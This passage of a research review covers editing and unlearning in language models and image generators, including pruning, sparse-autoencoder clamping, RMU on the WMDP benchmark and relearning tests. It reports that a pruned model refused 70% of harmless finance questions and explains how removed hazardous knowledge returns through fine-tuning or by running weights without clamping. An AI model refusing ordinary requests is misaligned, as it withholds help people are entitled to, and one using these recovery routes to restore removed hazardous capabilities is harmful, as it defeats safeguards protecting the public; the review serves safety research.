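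On WikiBigEdit, which uses real changes to Wikidata, longer sequences of edits clearly made editing less effective. On Llama-3-8B, the efficacy of StableEdit, a refinement of UltraEdit by Ma and colleagues, fell from 81.2% after 17,000 edits to 72.4% after 500,000. New facts also remained poorly connected to the rest of the model's knowledge. After about 17,000 edits to Mistral-7B, StableEdit's efficacy was 78.9%, but the model correctly answered only 37.2% of questions that combine two facts, compared with 29.9% when the edits had practically no effect.

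General ability has held up as far as anyone has tested it. Gu and colleagues found almost no change on four benchmarks, including MMLU, after 20,000 edits, and Ma and colleagues found scores close to the original on five language tasks after up to 30,000. Gu and colleagues reported success rates after 2 million edits but did not test general ability there, so we don't know whether the model was otherwise intact.

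### Erasing concepts from image generators

Work on image generators is closer to removal, because it aims to stop the model from drawing something, such as a particular person or an artist's style. The generator turns the prompt into vectors, and matrices in its cross-attention layers use these vectors to guide the picture. Developers can edit the matrices with much the same least-squares formula that MEMIT uses. They usually make the unwanted word produce something harmless instead, so this is also a kind of replacement.

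Earlier methods could generally erase fewer than five concepts at once. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) raised the number to 100. They tested their method by erasing 1, 5, 10 and then 100 celebrities while trying to keep 100 others. MACE trains a small add-on module for each concept, then merges the modules by solving for a joint change, because adding them up would make them interfere with each other. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses null-space protection similar to AlphaEdit's and can erase 100 concepts in about five seconds.

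The figures of 100 concepts and 2 million facts are not comparable, because the concepts occupy a smaller space and each one covers countless possible pictures. The prompt vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used test model, have 768 dimensions, so 100 unrelated concepts would take up 13% of them.

### What remains of the old limit

The limit of a few hundred edits came mostly from faulty methods. A coding error caused ROME's sudden collapses, and growing weights and leaking protection caused many of the later ones. With these problems fixed, models of about 8 billion parameters can take tens of thousands of edits and still do well on general tests. Not every current method can do this. After 20,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, *HiEdit* (2026), which picks different layers for different facts, gave correct answers in its case studies, while competing methods often failed or produced broken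 text, especially for the earliest edits. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) still lists gradual loss of general ability as one of two major limitations of existing editors.

Damage to adjacent knowledge has been more persistent. Unedited GPT-J has a specificity of 84% on CounterFact. This fell to about 60% after 5,000 edits with the repaired ROME and to about 61% after 20,877 edits with rescaled values, so the newer method made four times as many edits with similar damage. Some of this loss might also occur in a model trained on the false facts from the start, but no one has trained such a model for comparison.

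Edits that share a key are also still difficult. Standard benchmarks give almost every edit a different subject, and BetaEdit attaches each change to the subject's name. When Liu, Liu and Li instead attached changes to the last word of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", efficacy on Llama-3-8B was only 54.7% after 300 edits, and the model was ruined by 2,000 edits. They expect similar trouble when many edits concern the same subject. A developer removing a domain such as virology would have to make many such edits, because the domain contains thousands of facts about a limited number of viruses. An editor could therefore probably change fewer facts safely within one domain than across unrelated subjects.

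## Switching off growing shares of neurons and circuits

Editing changes a network's answers to chosen inputs, whereas ablation switches off parts of the network itself. Researchers can therefore raise the share of disabled neurons, heads or weights in even steps and measure the damage at each step. In these experiments, the damage depended much more on which parts were switched off than on how many.

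### Scoring neurons

Each neuron in a feed-forward layer produces a number, its activation, for every token. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used these activations to remove a model's ability to predict computer code. Their method, selective pruning, gives each neuron a score:

score = (average size of its activations on the forget set) / (average size on the retain set + ε),

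where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average activation of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6. One that averages 0.6 on both scores about 1, so it stays in the network for longer even though it contributes just as much to code.

Pochinkov and Schoots set the top-scoring 2% of feed-forward neurons to zero, recalculated the scores and repeated this until no neurons were left, which took 50 rounds. They rescored after each round because other parts of a network sometimes take over the work of those removed. Removing neurons in rounds worked only slightly better than removing the same share all at once.

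### The rising price of forgetting code

The procedure produces a whole trade-off curve. The forget set was code in many programming languages, and the retain set was general text with most of the code filtered out. The largest model, OPT-6.7B, dates from 2022.

| Accuracy lost on code | Accuracy lost on general text | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| about 35% | 5% | 7 to 1 |
| about 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 |

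Between these two points, forgetting rose by another 45 percentage points and general accuracy fell by another 15, a ratio of 3 to 1. Each point of forgetting therefore came with more than twice as much loss of general accuracy as at the start. Perplexity followed a similar pattern. When it had risen 64-fold on code, or six doublings, it had doubled once on general text.

This curve tracks forgetting one subject more thoroughly, which is different from forgetting more subjects. Pochinkov and Schoots also compared subjects and found that an image classifier could lose its ability to recognize birds with little effect on other classes. Python was harder to separate from code in general than code was from ordinary text. Python is a smaller target than code, so a narrower forget set doesn't guarantee less damage to other abilities if what remains is very similar to what was removed.

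The results also differed between models. The loss on code exceeded the loss on general text by up to 59.6 points in OPT-1.3B and up to 46.2 points in Pythia-1.4B. OPT's developers used dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, but Pythia's did not. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make each skill harder to remove by spreading it over more neurons. They now suspect that dropout makes neurons more specialized, but the two models also differ in other ways.

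None of these language experiments included a retrained model, so we can't say how much of the general loss was collateral damage. A smaller test on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, did include one. After selective pruning of the "rocket" class, the classifier recognized no rockets and classified 89.4% of the other pictures correctly. The retrained model got 90.1%, so the collateral damage from removing this one class was 0.7 percentage points.

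### Ten percent from one end, 35% from the other

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, showed how much the choice of neurons matters in four Qwen2.5 models specialized in mathematics or programming. They scored each neuron by taking its average activation on the model's specialty, subtracting its average on reading comprehension and everyday dialogue, and dividing the difference by the neuron's standard deviation. They then ranked the neurons by this score and removed neurons from either end of the ranking.

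When the neurons most tied to the specialty were switched off first, the models were close to failing at it after losing about 5% of their feed-forward neurons and failed completely near 10%. They produced repetitive or meaningless text instead of solutions. Their answers on other tasks stayed relatively stable, so the removal had not disabled the models entirely.

Starting from the other end, the decline was gradual. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

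| Neurons removed | Math, 7B | Math, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
| 10% | 92.2 | 82.1 | 79.3 | 45.1 |
| 20% | 85.7 | 68.9 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| 35% | 57.9 | 22.4 | 43.3 | 6.7 |
| 35%, then fine-tuned | 73.8 | 51.3 | 68.3 | 31.1 |

Siam and colleagues put the threshold at which losses become much steeper at 15–20% of neurons. The larger math model fits this pattern, losing 9 points over the first 20% and 28 over the next 15%, but the smaller code model lost 15 points with the first 5%. The decline probably speeds up because the ranking measures relative activity. Neurons that are active on every task rank low even if they are necessary for the specialty, and later cuts remove more of them.

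The test doesn't show what happens to closely related knowledge. Siam and colleagues left code out of the comparison tasks for the math models, and math out of those for the code models, because the two skills share structure. We therefore don't know whether a model that had lost the neurons most closely tied to math could still write programs. The recovery in the last row is also poor evidence about removing a skill, because those models had kept the neurons most closely tied to it.

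Newer and larger models also tolerate the loss of unimportant neurons. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) pruned six models that send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. The models kept 91–98% of their original performance after losing a quarter of the neurons in those experts. After losing half, four models kept 83–88% and the other two kept 61% and 66%.

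Removing more can even help when the parts removed do something unwanted. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) switched off attention heads that were redundant on a language benchmark, and the models then reproduced far fewer memorized passages. Fewer heads were redundant on a second benchmark, and removing those reduced memorization less. In both cases, the models maintained their performance on the benchmark used to choose the heads, though choosing them this way favours that result. Removing random heads could also suppress memorized text, but it severely damaged the model's language ability.

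### Weights that hardly overlap

Removing individual weights allows much finer cuts than removing whole neurons. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss to estimate how much worse a model would become at producing a given set of responses if that weight were zero. They selected the weights that mattered most for writing harmful responses, excluded those that also mattered for ordinary instructions, and set the remaining selected weights to zero.

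Removing 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion parameters, sharply reduced the models' ability to write harmful responses. Scores on most general benchmarks changed little. Removing the same number of random weights of similar magnitude had practically no effect on harmful responses or benchmark scores, so we can't predict the damage from removing such a small share without knowing which weights it includes.

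The cut did affect neighbouring subjects. Llama-3.1-8B refused 2.3% of harmless questions about personal finance before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. Two larger Qwen models still answered nearly all of them but often apologized first. Orgad and colleagues also found that harmful responses were easier to separate from general ability in larger models. In the Qwen family, they couldn't separate the two at 1.5 billion parameters, could do so at 7 billion only with significant damage, and did best at 14 and 32 billion.

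The same method failed on factual knowledge. When Orgad and colleagues removed the weights most important for answering trivia questions, the models' ability to write harmful responses fell roughly in proportion, although it was not the target. Pruning for harmful responses had at first done little other damage, but pruning for trivia did other damage from the start. This suggests that dangerous knowledge may be hard to remove selectively, because the ability that could be removed with little other damage was a way of responding rather than a body of knowledge. The models pruned for harmful responses could still explain why a request was harmful, and further training largely restored the harmful responses.

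Orgad and colleagues then compared the weights behind four abilities: writing harmful responses, refusing requests, explaining why a request is harmful and detecting that it is. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either. The index was below 0.033 for every pair, so two sets of equal size would share less than 6.4% of their weights.

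Even so, removing one ability could impair others. Without the refusal weights, models got worse at explanation and detection. Llama flagged more harmless requests as harmful, and Qwen missed more harmful ones. Removing Llama's explanation weights made its text less coherent across the harm-related tasks but not on trivia.

Low overlap is weaker evidence of independence than it seems. Each set contains only the top-ranked weights, so a weight that ranks just below the cutoff for explanation doesn't count as shared, even if explanation depends on it. A network also computes in stages, and one ability can use the results of another without sharing any of its weights. And if each set makes up a hundred-thousandth of the model, an overlap of 6% is thousands of times what chance would produce.

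### Skills spread over shared neurons

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, built an artificial task in which they knew which skills existed and how they depended on one another, because nobody knows this in advance for a language model. The input is a string of ones and zeros. Six control bits select one or more of six subtasks, and each subtask has its own three task bits. The network must decide whether the selected task bits contain an odd number of ones. If only subtask 0 is selected and its bits are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is no.

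Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two families of skills. One family consisted of subtasks 0, 1 and 2 and their combination, and the other of subtasks 3, 4 and 5 and their combination. No task bit belonged to both families, so the networks did not need to share neurons between them. Many networks still had some neurons that were important for subtasks in both families.

The researchers then tried to keep the first combined skill and remove the second. They removed the neurons that mattered least to the first skill, retrained briefly on that skill alone, and pruned as far as they could while still recovering 98% accuracy on it. The second skill was still partly recoverable in many networks but permanently lost in others, depending on the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and other chance elements of training. A removal experiment on a single network therefore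 may not generalize even to others with the same design and training data.

To separate the skills, Michaud and colleagues trained the networks further on the first skill with a sparsity penalty:

loss = error on the task + λ · Σ ‖w_g‖,

where w_g holds all the weights into and out of neuron g, ‖w_g‖ is its length and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls on every neuron equally hard, however small its weights have become. Neurons that contribute little to the task therefore shrink all the way to zero, and the task moves into those that remain. After this training, the researchers could prune more neurons without losing the first skill, and they could no longer recover the second at any level of pruning.

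The penalty creates localization after ordinary training, whereas Shilov and colleagues imposed localization from the start of training. But the penalty preserves one narrow skill and lets everything else decay, while a developer removing virology wants to preserve every other skill.

The evidence for localized skills was even weaker in a real language model. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B to specialize it in Python, removing either the neurons and internal dimensions with the least estimated effect on Python or a random selection. The targeted version was better at first, but after further training on Python the two performed almost equally, with losses of about 1.300 and 1.301 nats. They found no clear group of "Python neurons". This is consistent with the results of Siam and colleagues, who also saw targeted pruning beat random pruning before any retraining. Retraining can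 rebuild a skill in the remaining neurons, which hides the original difference.

Shared neurons become a practical problem when a developer removes many things at once. *Forget-It-All* (2026) removed multiple concepts from image generators by switching off neurons associated with them. Some of those neurons were active regardless of the concept. Switching them off too erased the concepts but ruined image quality, while sparing too many of them weakened the forgetting. So removing more concepts doesn't have to do proportionally more damage if the method can recognize the neurons that all the concepts share.

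### Turning off features instead of neurons

If skills don't correspond to neurons, researchers can look for units that match them better. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few "features" drawn from a list of thousands. Many features respond to one recognizable topic. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used these features to remove biology knowledge from two small Gemma models.

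They tested the models on WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy measure of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions a model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options, about 13.5% of the total.

One feature responded to text about evolution and natural selection, including a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the right answer a probability above 99%. To make the model give a wrong answer with the same confidence, the researchers had to force the feature to about −20 whenever it became active. This goes beyond ablation because it adds a strong signal in the opposite direction rather than only removing one.

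For larger removals, Farrell and colleagues excluded features that were often active on ordinary text and ranked the rest by how often they were active on hazardous biology text. They then clamped the top 10, 20 or 50 to a negative value.

| What they measured | Effect of clamping more features |
|---|---|
| Prediction error on general web text | Lowest with 10 features at a given level of forgetting, higher with 20 or 50 |
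| Accuracy on unrelated exam questions | No clear difference between 10, 20 and 50 |

Clamping extra features can disturb more ordinary text. Suppose each feature is active on 1% of ordinary tokens, independently of the others. Clamping ten features then disturbs about 10% of ordinary tokens, and clamping 50 disturbs about 40%. Farrell and colleagues gave 1% as an example of their cutoff, so the real figures should be lower, but they would grow in the same way. Features further down the ranking are also active less often on the biology text, so they add less forgetting.

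At similar levels of forgetting, clamping did more damage to performance on unrelated exam questions than RMU, which scrambles the model's representations of the forget set, but it appeared to add less prediction error on general text. In the older Gemma model, forcing random features to negative values whenever the biology features were active worked just as well as clamping the biology features themselves. Clamping may have worked there by detecting biology text and disrupting the computation, without removing anything specific. In the newer model, random features worked much less well.

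Clamping also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without the clamping. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes two kinds of later method. Dynamic SAE Guardrails intervenes or not depending on the input, which can leave unrelated text unaffected. SSPU and CRISP use features to guide permanent changes to the weights, but this brings back the usual problems of collateral damage and relearning.

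Later tests suggest that feature removal achieves little under a strict limit on side effects. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes a version of the WMDP-bio test that counts only settings where accuracy on MMLU stays above 0.99. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), unlearning scores for Gemma-2-2B were about 0.05 or lower, where higher scores mean more forgetting. However, several of the autoencoders tested used 1,000 to 2,000 features per token, compared with about 59 in the experiments by Farrell and colleagues. Features that are active so often may be too unspecific for switching them off to remove a topic cleanly.

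### Damage from the ablation itself

Ablation can exaggerate how much a network depended on the missing parts. Later layers are trained on certain patterns of activation, and setting a neuron to zero may produce patterns that did not occur in training. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) separated this effect from the loss of information by comparing different replacement values for the same share of neurons. Without ablation, Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 60.05% of the time.

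| Value given to the ablated attention neurons | Accuracy, 50% ablated | Accuracy, 90% ablated |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's most common value | 51.3% | 11.7% |
| Its average value | 49.7% | 10.8% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 9.5% |
| Values recorded on unrelated generated text | 17.9% | 4.1% |

A constant carries no information about the input, so the first three rows all remove the same information. Zeroing half of the neurons lowered the score by 12.0 points, but setting them to their most common values lowered it by only 8.8. At least a quarter of the damage from zeroing therefore came from unnatural activations. Experiments that use only zeros, as most pruning studies do, can overstate how much a skill depended on the neurons removed.

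A single test score can also move in the wrong direction as the removed fraction grows. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, studied a known circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then says that John handed over a drink, the circuit supplies Mary as the recipient's name. They removed feed-forward neurons by the size of their weights and left the attention heads in place.

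| Neurons removed | Right name preferred | Perplexity on simple stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 11.5 |
| 30% | 17.7% | 74.6 |
| 50% | 33.7% | 262 |
| 70% | 42.2% | 18,934 |

Random guessing would score 50% on the name task. With 30% of neurons removed, the circuit was intact but favoured the wrong name, so the model was confidently wrong. As more neurons were removed, this false signal weakened and accuracy rose towards chance, while the model's general language ability collapsed. Anyone who measured only the name task would conclude that removing 70% did less damage than removing 30%. The cause is uncertain. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the effect to the loss of the largest neurons, but according to their description of the method, they removed the smallest.

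Backup circuits cause the opposite error, making important parts look dispensable. The GPT-2 circuit includes heads that copy the right name to the output and backup heads that take over when those fail. If either of two heads can do a job, the model loses the ability only when both are removed, so a ranking based on removing one head at a time will rate both as unimportant.

Backups are also one possible explanation for accelerating damage. If every function had exactly one backup and a developer removed parts at random, a function would fail only when both of its parts were gone. Removing 10% of the parts would destroy 1% of the functions, removing 50% would destroy 25%, and removing 90% would destroy 81%. Mistral lost 20% of its original accuracy when half of its attention neurons were set to zero, and 84% when nine tenths were. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since accuracy isn't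 a measure of how many functions survive, and unnatural activations cause part of the loss.

Rescoring after every round, as Pochinkov and Schoots did, can detect a backup once it has become active, but it can't show whether a skill would return with further training. They did not test this on the models from which they had removed coding ability, because retraining language models was too expensive for them.

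## Removing a hazardous domain from a trained model

Removing a whole hazardous field differs from removing particular statements because, as Xu and colleagues point out, nobody can list everything in it. A model's knowledge of biosecurity includes paraphrases and implications that never appeared in its training data. The developer therefore works from a sample, and the method has to extend the forgetting to the rest of the field but not to harmless biology.

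### A test that is safe to publish

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test for this task, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

Publishing questions about the most dangerous knowledge would help an attacker, so the researchers asked about precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge. They expected that a model that lacked these would also lack the most dangerous knowledge. To check this, they used 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to release. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

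The questions test whether a model recognizes facts, so a high score doesn't show that it could combine them into a working plan. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model lacks the knowledge. That is reasonable for an ordinary model but less so after unlearning, which may have disrupted the model's answers without removing the knowledge.

### Scrambling the activations

The same paper introduced RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It trains the model to minimize this loss:

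L = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over hazardous tokens + α · average of ‖h − h₀‖² over ordinary tokens.

Here h is the vector of activations at one chosen layer, and h₀ is the vector that the original model produces there for the same token. The developer chooses a random vector u of length 1 and keeps it fixed. The first term moves the activations for all hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, c·u. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text close to h₀, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

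Li and colleagues attribute most of RMU's effect to the size of the change in activations rather than its direction, because later layers have trouble processing activations that are much larger than usual. RMU changes the feed-forward weights of only three layers.

The forget set contained the biology papers on which the WMDP questions were based and passages from GitHub about offensive hacking. The retain set was text from Wikipedia. The researchers alternated updates between the two hazardous fields. They did not remove chemistry because they weren't sure that doing so was worth the loss of general ability. The table gives the percentage of questions that three models answered correctly before and after RMU. The last four rows are single subjects within MMLU, the general-knowledge exam.

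| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
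| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

RMU was a large advance in 2024 because it removed most of the measurable knowledge in two fields at once and lowered general-knowledge scores by only one or two points. The best of three older methods left Zephyr with 43.8% on WMDP biology and still lowered its MMLU score to 51.2%. On these overall scores, removing a whole domain appears to do less damage than removing a few dozen invented authors with gradient ascent.

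### What an average over 57 subjects hides

RMU did more damage in the subjects closest to the forget set. Zephyr lost 3% of its margin over guessing on MMLU as a whole, but 11% in college biology, half in computer security and 97% in virology. After RMU, Yi did no better than guessing in virology. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removes too much, since these questions cover introductory material that they wanted to keep.

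Such losses barely change a model's MMLU score because the exam covers 57 subjects. If all of them counted equally, Zephyr's 26.5-point fall in virology would lower the average by less than half a point. The geometry of erased directions suggested that the first losses should appear in knowledge close to the forget set, but a broad exam mostly measures knowledge far from it.

The effect extends beyond weapons. Li and colleagues used RMU to remove ordinary school and university subjects from Zephyr, and tested a neighbouring subject each time.

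| Subject removed | Score on that subject | Neighbouring subject | Score on the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 |
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 |

The margin over guessing fell by about three quarters in jurisprudence and about a fifth in econometrics, so the damage to a neighbouring subject depends heavily on which two subjects are involved. In mathematics, Zephyr started less than 10 points above guessing and lost more than half of that margin, although Li and colleagues describe the change as small.

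The choice of retain set helps explain the damage. Wikipedia text protects general knowledge, but little in the loss penalizes forgetting virology. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology papers to help the model keep such knowledge, but didn't use them because RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set. Training on closely related text tends to restore the knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove.

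We can't be sure how much of the virology loss is collateral damage, because nobody retrained these models without the hazardous papers. A retrained model would presumably still know introductory virology from textbooks and encyclopedias, so collateral damage is probably a large share of the loss. Many researchers still measure retention on WMDP by overall MMLU accuracy, including in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026), which both still use Zephyr-7B.

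### When the two kinds of text share a vocabulary

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, tested what happens when the retain set does come from the same field. Their method, SRMU, changes where RMU pushes. For each dimension of the activations, it compares the average activation on hazardous text, v_f, with the average on retained text, v_r:

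importance = log(1 + v_f / (v_r + ε)).

SRMU scales these values so that the largest is 1, multiplies each by a random sign, and uses the result as the new target. It therefore pushes hardest on the dimensions that respond mainly to hazardous text.

The researchers describe 20–30% overlap between the forget and retain sets in the harder test, meaning shared words. The biology sets shared 20.8% of single words and 5.5% of two-word sequences, and the cybersecurity sets shared 27.5% and 12.3%. These figures don't measure how many facts or internal representations the sets share. The table shows Zephyr's scores, with WMDP averaged over biology and cybersecurity.

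| Method | WMDP, Wikipedia as retain set | MMLU, Wikipedia as retain set | WMDP, same-field retain set | MMLU, same-field retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 58.5 | 54.7 | 58.5 |
| RMU | 28.4 | 56.9 | 44.8 | 51.9 |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.0 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 51.2 |
| SRMU | 27.2 | 57.1 | 37.7 | 52.5 |

With Wikipedia as the retain set, SRMU is only slightly better than RMU. With the same-field retain set, it forgets considerably more than the other two methods at a similar MMLU score, so its trade-off is better. But Chen and colleagues go too far in calling it robust to the overlap. With the same-field set, the model keeps 43% of its margin over guessing on the hazardous questions, compared with 7% with Wikipedia, and loses 6 points on MMLU instead of 1.4. All three methods have a worse trade-off when they have to separate similar texts.

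A same-field retain set might still be worth using despite that drawback if it preserved the model's knowledge of virology and computer security. Chen and colleagues don't report scores for individual subjects, so we don't know whether it did. They also didn't try to recover the hazardous knowledge.

### Protecting the harmless side of the boundary

Another approach directly identifies the harmless part of a dual-use field. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) uses pairs of requests from the same field, one hazardous and one legitimate. The method passes the legitimate requests through the model, records the inputs to a layer, and finds the directions that hold 95% of those inputs' squared length. It then shields those directions from weight updates with the same projection that Belieni and colleagues used to protect earlier unlearning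 requests from later ones.

The more of the harmless field a developer tries to protect, the less room remains for removal. In the layers Ronchetti changed, the protected directions took up only 8% of the dimensions, but that estimate comes from 100 harmless requests. In measurements elsewhere in the network, the protected share rose from 4% of the dimensions with 10 requests to 16% with 100 and 27% with 500, which is still few requests for a field such as virology. Protecting 99% of the squared length instead of 95% raised the share to 59%.

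The table shows results for the version that trains a small add-on to the weights by gradient ascent on hazardous text.

| Model | Hazardous requests answered | Harmless requests answered afterwards | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 100% | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 100% | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 100% | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
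| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 99.8% | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

Qwen refused far more hazardous requests without refusing more harmless ones, but its score on the hazardous questions barely changed. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusing and leaves the facts in place. SmolLM3, which almost never refused anything beforehand, showed no benefit.

Granite is the only model that lost much hazardous knowledge, but it also lost 73% of its margin over guessing on MMLU. It still answered 99.8% of the harmless requests. This score counts any answer that isn't a refusal, right or wrong, so it can't show that a model has kept its knowledge of the harmless field.

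### Bringing facts back by training on other facts

With the settings Chen and colleagues used, RMU takes only 150 updates, each on four passages of at most 768 tokens. That is less than half a million tokens of hazardous text, well below the smallest forget set in the *MUSE* news test. Such brief training raises the question of whether RMU can remove two fields of knowledge or only block access to them.

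Li and colleagues found some evidence that the knowledge had been removed. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the right answers from the unlearned models' activations, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. But a probe can fail even if the knowledge is still there. RMU scrambles the activations at an early layer, so all later layers receive scrambled input. It doesn't change the weights of those later layers, which may hold many of the facts. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, its score on the hazardous questions recovered.

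That test leaves some doubt, since training on the forget set could teach the model the facts again. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids this problem by using facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. After unlearning all of them, Deeb and Roger retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. If the model answers those correctly, the knowledge must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

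Researchers applied RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B, using historical dates, MMLU subjects and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They then retrained the models on 628 facts for at most six passes. When unlearning had reduced accuracy on retained knowledge by no more than 5%, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining.

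The 88% is a ratio of raw scores, so it somewhat overstates recovery. If the original model scored 70%, guessing alone would count as 36% recovery, and 88% recovery would mean that about four fifths of the margin over guessing had come back, which is still most of the knowledge. Some of the gain on WMDP may also reflect better guessing. A later study of WMDP's cybersecurity questions found that the right answer was the longest option in 52% of the questions on which retraining helped and in 14% of the others. Such guessing can't explain the recovery of historical dates.

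Deeb and Roger also tested invented birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning. After unlearning with gradient difference or training on wrong answers, recovery rates were below 35%, about what guessing would produce. Facts from a short round of fine-tuning seem easier to remove permanently than facts from pretraining. This matters for the evidence on growing forget sets because much of it comes from TOFU, where models also learn the facts through fine-tuning.

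### Leaving the shared representations alone

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) argues that ordinary unlearning is easy to reverse because it disrupts general representations that many facts share. Making a model forget the capital of France, for example, also weakens its knowledge of the capital of Spain. Retraining on any text from the same field repairs those representations, which also restores the "forgotten" fact.

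The method, CIR, filters out the shared part before changing any weights. For one token, the usual update to a layer is proportional to g·aᵀ, where a is the layer's input and g is the gradient at its output. CIR collects these vectors over the whole forget set and finds their mean and the main directions in which they vary. It removes the mean and 24 directions from a, removes the mean and 36 directions from g, and multiplies what is left to form the new update. This assumes that anything common to many hazardous sentences is too general to belong to one dangerous fact.

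The researchers stopped CIR once prediction error on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Neither of two older methods lowered accuracy by more than one point under that limit, so they allowed those methods a 3% rise. After Llama 3.1 8B was retrained on other facts from the same field, CIR's reduction in accuracy was still 80 times as large as the better older method's for biology and 30 times as large for cybersecurity.

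Such ratios are large mostly because the older methods had almost no lasting effect. A score can fall by at most 75 points before it reaches guessing, so a factor of 80 means that the older method's lasting reduction was under one point. When the researchers ran CIR without training on retained text, accuracy after retraining was 51% for biology and 41% for cybersecurity, well above guessing. Their best results were much closer to complete removal, at least for biology.

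Across the 50 unlearning runs they compared, removal that did more damage wasn't harder to reverse. Forgetting survived retraining if it happened before prediction error on retained text had risen by 0.1%, but retraining reversed most of the forgetting that happened later. Letting CIR do up to 1% damage brought little further lasting benefit.

The table compares how much retraining each study used. The models and tests differ, so the amounts don't give an exact ranking. Shilov and colleagues trained the Wikipedia model.

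| Model and method | Retraining | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, RMU and two simpler methods | 628 other facts, up to 6 passes | At least 88% of the original accuracy |
| Mistral 7B, RMU | The cybersecurity forget set, until the loss levelled off | The score on hazardous questions |
| Wikipedia model, RMU | 13 million tokens of biology | Original performance in biology |
| Qwen3.5-4B, boundary method | 100 updates on 200 hazardous passages | Nothing, but unlearning had removed only 1.2 points |
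| Llama 3.1 8B, CIR | Four fifths of a few hundred facts or fewer, 100 passes | Little, for biology |

### Does the model survive because the knowledge does?

RMU may spare general ability because it removes almost nothing. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of this in image classifiers. Changing only the last layer brought accuracy on the forgotten class close to zero and left accuracy on the other classes intact. The network's internal features still distinguished the forgotten images well enough for a linear probe to recover nearly the original accuracy. A method that disconnects knowledge in this way could appear to remove a great deal with little damage, but we could not infer from that how much damage actual removal would do.

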